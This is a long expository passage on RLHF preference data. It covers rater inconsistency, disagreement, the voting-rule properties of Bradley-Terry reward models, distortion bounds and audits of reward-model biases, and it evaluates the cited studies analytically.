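The interventions didn't always have the intended effect. When participants moved from the van game to a new one with a spaceship, training in partial return carried over but training in regret didn't, possibly because the regret training had tired people out. In a version of the van game with random tunnels, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They meant the question to draw attention to where the van ended up, including by luck, but it moved choices significantly towards regret, which doesn't count luck.

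A closer fit between people's choices and the assumed model didn't guarantee a better reward function either. People trained in partial return followed that model closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices produced worse driving than those learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return, which meant that the trained people's choices didn't contain enough information to recover the reward function.

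The researchers say their methods change only how a person expresses their underlying reward function, not the function itself. That is plausible in the van experiment, because the experimenters had taught everyone what each outcome was worth. A developer collecting opinions on chatbot answers has no such list of values, and so can't tell whether a new question leads people to express the same values differently or to judge something else. For example, raters may choose a reply that comforts the user when asked which has the better immediate outcome, but one that suggests seeing a doctor when asked which shows better judgement.

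When developers train raters to follow a formula, its success at predicting their choices is weak evidence that it describes people in general. The formula becomes part of the instructions, like OpenAI's rule about ranking helpfulness against truthfulness, and developers need to justify it in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a developer might deliberately collect judgements based on both partial return and regret. In the case of a lottery, raters who follow partial return can report that winning is better than losing, while raters who follow regret can report that buying the ticket was a mistake.

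People also adjust their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Such a choice reflects what the rater wants the system to learn, which can differ from what the rater would choose personally.

### Whether there is a preference to report

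These accounts all assume that the rater has a view and that the difficulty is interpreting it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no settled view. They draw on six decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later studies found that people form many preferences on the spot. Doctors and patients, for instance, can react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", though both describe the same risk.

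Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Each example shows one person's scores for the same reply on different occasions.

| Kind of response | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
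| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the item or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

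They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two answers, or check whether someone's answers to several questions about the same value are consistent. Most preference datasets can't support such tests because they rarely contain two judgments of the same item by the same person.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% among 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, so it is unclear how often people score similar items inconsistently. Some of the differences may be justified, since 70 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts but different replies.

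Only 44 cases had the same prompt, the same reply and the same chatbot. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine. All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, but this is partly a result of the method, because the coders counted the lack of any plausible basis for a preference as a reason to choose that category. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether someone who gave "Hi there!" a 10 had no opinion, was annoyed that day or slipped with the mouse. The 44 cases also exclude everyone who answered consistently, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind is overall.

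The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. It covered seven pairs of prompts and 100 raters. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For the other four pairs, one researcher had decided in advance which prompt was more harmful, but 7.9% of the time raters scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher.

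Together, these strongly inconsistent ratings make up 11.6% of the total. The headline rate for PluriHarms is higher, at 35.7%, because the paper counts every difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of those 240 differences were in the direction the researchers expected.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases and "shifts mean ratings by over 13 points". If that is right, judgements about safety depend heavily on people whose answers may mean very little.

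The 13.2 points are the gap between raters above and below the median for inconsistency. The more consistent raters judged prompts more harmful. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

The measure of inconsistency is a bigger concern. It doesn't use repeated or reworded items. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that person. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Consider two raters and two prompts from the PluriHarms wording test:

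| | Rater who scores by topic | Rater who scores by request |
|---|---|---|
| Which household items do people misuse for self-injury, so that I can avoid the risks? | 90 | 30 |
| What might people use for self-injury, and why is it risky? | 90 | 70 |
| Variation within the theme | None | Large |

In the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues say the prompt with a stated safety purpose should get the lower score, so the rater who scores according to the request is right. But the filter makes that rater look less consistent. The personal baseline adjusts for how widely a rater uses the scale overall, but it can't separate careless variation within a theme from careful distinctions.

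The limits of the scale may also partly explain why consistent raters seem stricter. The standard deviation can reach 50 when ratings average 50, but only about 22 when they average 95, so someone who gives nearly everything in a theme a very high score will look consistent. The 18.6% figure shows that the choice of raters matters a lot, but it doesn't establish that the remaining raters have more genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model.

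### What unstable answers do to a reward model

Both datasets contain scores, but reward models usually learn from comparisons, and people's comparisons were more consistent than their scores in the 2017 experiments. Someone who can't decide whether "Hi there!" deserves 50 or 100 may easily prefer it to an insult. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many judgements in RLHF, especially those between answers of clearly different quality, probably reflect stable preferences. They are mainly concerned about questions of values, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or offers the right kind of emotional support.

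Some instability in a rater's choices is also compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that impressions vary between occasions. If a rater picks one answer 75% of the time, the model gives the two answers a modest score gap of 1.1, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. Even raters with no view at all do limited harm if they guess at random. They do more harm when they all rely on the same cue, such as length, because the reward model then learns a preference that none of them has.

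Repeating questions won't reveal that raters understand the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could pass every consistency test while judging a different quality. Psychologists call this a failure of *measurement invariance*. To detect it, a developer would have to interview raters about how they understood the question or look for groups that respond differently to particular items. If the raters disagree because they value different things, a separate reward model for each might help, but if they have only read one word differently, a clearer instruction might be enough.

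## Disagreement among raters and how one score combines it

Raters with clear, settled views still disagree. Developers usually pool their choices and fit a single reward model without using information about who made each choice. The Bradley-Terry model describes one rater whose impressions vary, so the fit is the same whether 30% of raters consistently prefer the less popular response or every rater chooses it 30% of the time.

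### How often raters disagree, and why

Few figures on rater agreement are available for the early datasets. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) puts agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers in the 2022 data at about 63%, where chance would give 50%. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller picture of two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using individual judgements that had previously been available only as combined labels.

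| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| What raters did | Chose an answer or a tie | Scored each answer from 1 to 5 |
| Pairs on which preferences diverged | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

A pair counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The two datasets used different tasks, so the gap between 39% and 24% may not mean that one group of raters was more divided. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it used data that overstated how much the raters agreed.

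Some of this disagreement must come from people who would not give the same answer twice. To find other causes, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs. A pair can have several causes, and these were among the most common:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
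| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explained in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two careful raters could disagree about which answer is better. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the three researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6).

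Disagreement about safety is often related to raters' social backgrounds. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES, a dataset of safety judgements in which demographic factors predicted much of the disagreement. It also cites earlier work in which experts often failed to resolve ordinary raters' disagreements and added new ones that reflected their professions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes such systematic variation from random variation. Adding more raters averages out the random variation but not the systematic variation.

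Ordinary reward models barely distinguish such divisions from agreement. Zhang and colleagues fitted one to HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap it predicted between the better and worse answer in each pair. The gap averaged 1.57 points where raters agreed, 0.86 where most called a tie, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in both directions. A policy trained on these scores would gain almost as much reward for an answer that only some raters prefer as for one that they all prefer.

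### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples are the rater's identity and the instruction the rater was following, such as whether to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average rate of winning against the other answers.

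The proof starts from a property of the best-fitting scores. With n answers to a prompt, the scores r satisfy the following equation for every answer a:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

The right side is the Borda count, where P(a ≻ b) is the share of raters' choices that favor a over b. The left side is the model's predicted average win rate for a. Fitting makes the two equal, and the predicted rate rises with the score, so an answer that wins more often overall gets a higher score. The model can be wrong about individual pairs as long as its errors cancel over all of an answer's opponents. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how voting theory applies to RLHF, reports that this equation appears in Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

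The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any answer. Halpern and colleagues state a more general version in which the two answers are drawn independently from the same distribution, which need not be uniform. The Borda count then becomes the win rate against a random draw from that distribution.

The assumption about scores is less realistic, because a real network uses the same parameters for every answer and cannot adjust one score without moving others. Ge and others proved in 2024 that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted scores can violate even the weakest requirement in voting theory, which is that an answer everyone prefers should rank higher. The fit may rank a unanimous pair wrongly if the two answers' features barely differ and doing so improves comparisons that affect the loss more.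 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that such a model can fail to follow the majority on individual pairs. These are constructed cases, and neither source estimates how often such failures occur in practice.

### When a few users have much more at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose answer A mentions the grant, answer B leaves it out, and the answers are worth this much to each group:

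| | Share of users | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 0.80 |

A has the higher average value. But if every student picks the answer that is better for them, B wins 80% of comparisons and scores 1.39 points higher. With a KL penalty strength of 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to write either answer, the trained chatbot is about a million times more likely to write B than A.

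Mistakes can change the result. Suppose students choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and pick the wrong answer 1% of the time when the difference in value is a full point. High-income students, who have only 0.1 at stake, then pick B just 61% of the time. Low-income students almost always pick A, so B wins 49% of all comparisons and A gets the higher score. The answer the chatbot learns to give therefore depends on how careful the students are, even when their preferences stay the same.

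Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons like these. Suppose A is worth 0 to every user. If B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, its average is 1. If B is worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, its average is −1. In both cases, half the users choose B over A if they choose without error.

They also find that the fitted order is right when people's differences from the average value of each answer are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That is plausible if people differ only in small, random ways, but it fails in the Pell Grant example, where students differ far more about B than about A. The answer with the higher average is also not always the better choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be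 quite dangerous.

### When a third answer decides between two

Five raters rank three answers to a prompt. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

In this example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda count because raters always prefer it to C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting score for B is 0.31 above A's, so the model predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer removes C and refits the model, A's score is 0.41 above B's, even though the raters' preferences between A and B haven't changed.

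A is the *Condorcet winner*, meaning that it beats every other answer by majority vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to pick such an answer as a known defect that RLHF inherits from Borda. There is still a reasonable case for B, because every rater ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics of Borda object that this gives bland answers an advantage.

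C's influence is harder to defend because it depends on how often the developer's own model writes C. In the version of the theorem with independent draws, B ranks first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so extra paraphrases of C can put B ahead of A. Procaccia and others proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide when two answers count as close.

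Routine data cleaning can also change which answer wins. When several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice and treat the other votes as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a model to such labels amounts to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote. Under that rule A wins, because it beats two answers and B beats one.

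Raters can also gain by lying under Borda. The three who want A actually prefer B to C. If two of them claim to prefer C, B's win rate against C drops from 100% to 60% and its average falls to 50%, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this weakness from voting theory and do not test whether raters exploit it. A contractor paid per comparison has little reason to lie, but users who care how a chatbot treats a political topic might do so if they knew their feedback would train it.

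### How much average value RLHF can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly a training method can serve its users on average. In their model, each user gets a *utility* between 0 and 1 from each answer. Users choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula with their utilities multiplied by a number η, so a larger η means fewer mistakes. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

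They compared RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which doesn't give each answer a score. It uses a model that takes two answers and predicts how many raters prefer each, and looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

P is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer from policy π to one from a rival policy π′. In practice, developers approximate the solution by training a policy against versions of itself.

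The results use the quantity

$$D=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

| | Policy can give any answer | Policy must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | At most D²; at least about η for large η | Can grow exponentially with η |

When η is 4.6, a user prefers the worst possible answer to the best one 1% of the time. D is then 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. RLHF without a limit on how far the policy moves guarantees 18%. Direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

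D is a lower bound for every method because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose one user in a hundred gets a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer, while the remaining 99 get about 0.004 from every answer except A. With η at 4.6, every pair of answers splits 50–50, so the data can't distinguish A from the others, even though it is worth 2.34 times as much on average. Such a population is unusual because almost everyone is nearly indifferent, so the bound describes what a method can guarantee but is a poor guide to typical losses.

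The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the policy can give. In the proof, nearly all comparisons involve answer C, so the fitted scores are accurate about C but can rank A and B in the wrong order. The reference model rarely writes C, and the policy has to stay close to that model, so it is left to choose between A and B. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference model itself, which is closer to how OpenAI and Anthropic collected their early data. They know only that the distortion can still reach about η in that case.

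Nash learning would pick A in the example with five raters, whether or not C is present. When majority preferences form a cycle, it has to mix answers, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. For three goldfish poems that each beat the next 70% of the time, Nash learning without a KL penalty gives each poem a third of the time. But if students choose without error in the Pell Grant example, B wins 80% of comparisons and Nash learning always gives B, just as RLHF does. Its guarantee covers the average over the whole population, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups. That paper looks for a policy that meets the guarantee for several overlapping groups at once, but somebody has to name the groups in advance.

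### Predicting a spread of scores

One remedy is to have a single reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a developer can see where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two such *distributional* models. One predicts an average and a variance, and the other gives a probability to each of ten possible scores.

They tested both on Anthropic's data, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard so that a model couldn't guess the standard from the prompt. Then they gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The ten-score model did so 32% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, but 13% when they compared the lowest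 1% of each predicted range. It also predicted which harmless answers people found more helpful almost as well as the ordinary model (66% against 68%).

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could tell a strongly divided pair from one on which raters agreed. Ordinary reward models, judged by the gap between their scores, succeeded 40% to 49% of the time, while guessing would succeed half the time. The best distributional models were better than chance but far from reliable, reaching 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Siththaranjan and colleagues' average-and-variance method did worse than these. It also predicted individual choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with about 66% and 68% for an ordinary model.

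The developer still has to decide how to rank an answer whose plausible scores vary widely. Ranking answers by their lowest plausible score would favour mentioning the Pell Grant, if the model had learned how much low-income students lose without it. But it would also let a small group that objects to any discussion of contraception keep the subject out of everyone's answers. With a range of scores, the developer no longer has to accept the majority's view by default, but must decide how much weight a strong minority objection deserves. The comparisons only help a little with this decision, since an 80% win rate fits many combinations of average and spread.

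### Separate models for groups or persons

A developer can also avoid combining all raters into one score. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that group raters by demographics or by their pattern of choices and fit a reward model to each group. Other systems estimate a few numbers for each person from a handful of their choices and use them to adjust a shared model. A chatbot trained in either way could tell low-income students about the Pell Grant and not mention it to other students.

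Personalisation works best when people want different answers for themselves, as with length or format. The developer has to decide which differences the chatbot may act on, and whether it may infer a student's family income to do so. Some requests also affect other people. If a user wants instructions for cutting down a stop sign, a model fitted to that user's wishes would supply them, so the developer needs a rule for when personal preferences stop counting. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

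If everyone has to get the same answer, a developer who trains a separate model for each group still has to combine them. One approach maximises the score of the worst-off group, so the result depends on how the developer defined the groups. Another samples from the models in proportion to each group's size, so a fifth of all students would hear about the grant, whatever their income. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

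Collecting more comparisons from each rater would make some of these choices better informed. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong, opposite views. Two per person are enough to identify the different types of rater, under mild conditions on the structure of their preferences. A developer could then pursue goals other than the highest average, though the data can't determine which goal to choose. For example, an answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first.

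### Choosing the voting rule openly

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) argue in *Differential Voting* that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining raters. They replace the Bradley-Terry loss with other loss functions, each corresponding to a different voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning the win rates first and choosing the rule afterwards, since Borda and Copeland both need only win rates. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims for the highest average utility, which requires treating one person's unit of utility as equal to another's.

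The choice matters in both of the worked examples, assuming that people choose without error:

| Rule | Pell Grant example | Five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | A | Rankings alone cannot settle it |
| Best result for the worst-off user | A | Rankings alone cannot settle it |
| Borda count (standard RLHF) | B | B |
| Copeland rule (majority labels) | B | A |
| Nash learning | B | A |

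Choosing a voting rule openly has the advantage that people can object to it. A user who learns that a chatbot follows the Copeland rule can argue that the rule neglects minorities, whereas few people would think to raise that objection to a loss function. But the developer still has to pick the rule and decide who votes, and also controls the list of candidates, which an election normally fixes before anyone votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's point that a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space, and that the model changes while the developer is still collecting votes.

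## What trained reward models respond to

A trained reward model is a network that scores any text, so researchers can test it directly if its developer publishes it. They collect pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as formatting or a pronoun, and check which answer scores higher. These audits cover published models, so their results may not hold for the private reward models behind commercial chatbots.

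### Length, format and agreement with the user

A benchmark called RM-Bench measures how much style affects scores. Each test pair contains a better and a worse answer to the same question. In "easy" pairs, the better answer also has the more elaborate style, with more detail and formatting. In "normal" pairs the styles match, and in "hard" pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives the share of pairs in which several older reward models scored the better answer higher:

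| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| InternLM2-20B | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |

The Skywork model is less accurate than random guessing when the worse answer looks better. InternLM2-20B is less accurate than Skywork on easy pairs, but its accuracy drops only 11 points from normal to hard pairs. Models therefore differ a lot in how much style can lower their accuracy.

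In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, first on the text alone and then with four extra measurements: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the text-only models scored below 0.74, while the best model with the extra measurements reached 0.84. Each measurement had only a weak effect by itself, and combinations mattered more, so length doesn't seem to simply add to an answer's score.

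A reward model that predicts raters' choices more accurately can also be more biased, because it reproduces habits such as a hurried rater's preference for long answers. It could also learn to reward agreement with the user, often called *sycophancy*. If the rater is also the person who asked the question, and she tends to pick answers that share her opinion, a model that predicts her choices well will score those answers higher. An audit could test for this by changing only the opinion stated in the prompt and checking whether the same answer's score changes.

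### Feature imprints

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, developed a way to measure many features at once. They divided features into *targets*, which the developer wants the reward model to learn, and *spoilers*, which it may learn by accident. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each text in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs had each of 19 features. The targets were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted the equation

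$$r(t)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t(\tau)+\varepsilon$$

Here r(t) is the reward model's score for text t, α is a constant for each prompt, and t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β is the *feature imprint*, the number of points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same, and ε is the part of the score that the features don't explain.

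The researchers applied this to a small OpenAssistant reward model before and after it was trained on Anthropic's data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 2.09 means raters would choose the harmless text 89% of the time, and a gap of 0.81 means they would choose the eloquent text 69% of the time. Training moved the scores towards the targets but left a sizeable reward for eloquent writing. The researchers chose the labels "target" and "spoiler", and a developer building a writing assistant might count eloquence as a target.

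After training, the model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call *alignment resistance*. In 8% of all pairs, the model had agreed with the human choice before training and disagreed afterwards. Some of these disagreements aren't failures of the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched it both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model matched it neither time. Either many of those human labels were mistakes, or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a bias. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its workers only about 63% of the time, so it makes little sense to aim for perfect agreement with the labels.

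### The best and worst one-word answers

The methods described so far test features that researchers thought of in advance. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" *Tokens* are the words or fragments of words in which a language model writes text. The study used ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, few enough to score them all.

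One developer made two reward models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Llama version gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, below "jihadists" and above only a piece of programming code. The Gemma version's lowest-scoring tokens included "blacks", slurs, and words for murder and rape.

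These words scored below tens of thousands of other tokens, almost all of which are also bad answers to the question, so failing to answer it doesn't alone explain their low scores. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear in the training data mainly in rejected answers, often because the conversation was offensive. A reward model trained on such data to discourage insults could also learn to give the groups' names low scores.

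Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. With each word's emotional tone held constant, the effect was significant in five of the ten models when the question asked for the greatest thing and in eight when it asked for the worst. Developers don't ask raters to reward common words, so the researchers think the effect may come from pretraining, where the network learns which words are frequent. Chatbots rarely write one-word answers like these, but a partial search of longer answers found similar patterns.

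### Stereotypes that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Misaligned by Reward*, turned existing tests of bias, safety and morality into pairs of answers. The first version covered five reward models and two chat models used in place of reward models. The best accuracy was 70.5% on safety, 69.6% on everyday moral norms and 66.5% on ethical reasoning. The revised version, retitled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, draws on 27 models and examines five strong ones closely. Leading models scored 88% to 95% on the same test of moral norms, so much of the failure in the first version probably reflects its weaker models.

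The results on stereotypes are more worrying. StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of each one. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", for example, the man is either probably a terrorist or a pacifist. A positive log-odds figure means that the model more often scores the anti-stereotype higher. These are the results for Skywork-8B, one of the five strong models, with the log-odds converted into percentages:

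| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Stereotype scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 0.289 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 0.416 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral because biases in opposite directions cancel. The figure for religion is uncertain because it rests on few pairs, but the pattern for gender and profession is common. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite in either category.

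A model can also avoid stereotypes but fail to reward relevance. StereoSet includes a third continuation that is unrelated to the context. Four of the five strong models scored the stereotypical continuation above the irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, as a model that rewards relevance should, but InternLM2-7B scored the irrelevant one higher in 56% of pairs. That figure dropped to about 13%, though, when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text.

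Two tests of gender bias can also give conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B showed no preference between male and female versions on WinoGender, where only the pronoun changes, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. A developer who ran only WinoGender would have missed this bias.

### Whose opinions score highest

Survey questions about politics or family life have no correct answer, but a reward model can still score the options. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with people's answers to such questions. One source was OpinionQA, which has 493 questions from American surveys and the answers of 60 social groups. Elle converted each model's scores into probabilities and measured how far these were from each group's answers, which gave an alignment figure between 0 and 1, where 1 means a perfect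 match.

On a second dataset, PRISM, the figure for all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's Pythia 7B. But a high figure need not mean that a model shares people's views, because the measure partly reflects how evenly the model scores the options. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four options on an ordered scale. Under Elle's measure for such questions, a reward model that gives all four the same score gets 0.83, while one that strongly favours the most popular option gets 0.67.

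The order of the groups is more informative. The seven models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The ranks don't show how large the differences between groups are, and groups whose opinions are more evenly spread could rank higher for the reason above. Elle also found no evidence that adding instructions to the prompt could steer the models away from their biases.

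### Preference data or the network beneath

The same developer trained the "love" and "freedom" models on the same preference data, which suggests that the difference came from the pretrained networks. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 versions of the question and with word lists that psychologists use. *Agency* words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "friends", concern relationships. In answer to positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The original Llama and Gemma models, from which the reward models were built, showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

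The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed only during the first third of training. In runs with different amounts of data, the gap shrank substantially only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two models by another team showed a large gap after more than 630,000, though that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the original network's abilities.

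This makes sense because hardly any rater has compared "love" with "freedom" as an answer. Where the comparisons give little guidance, the network relies on what it learned in pretraining. Neither word is a wrong answer, but a developer who picks a base model for its speed or price is also choosing which word the reward model favors.

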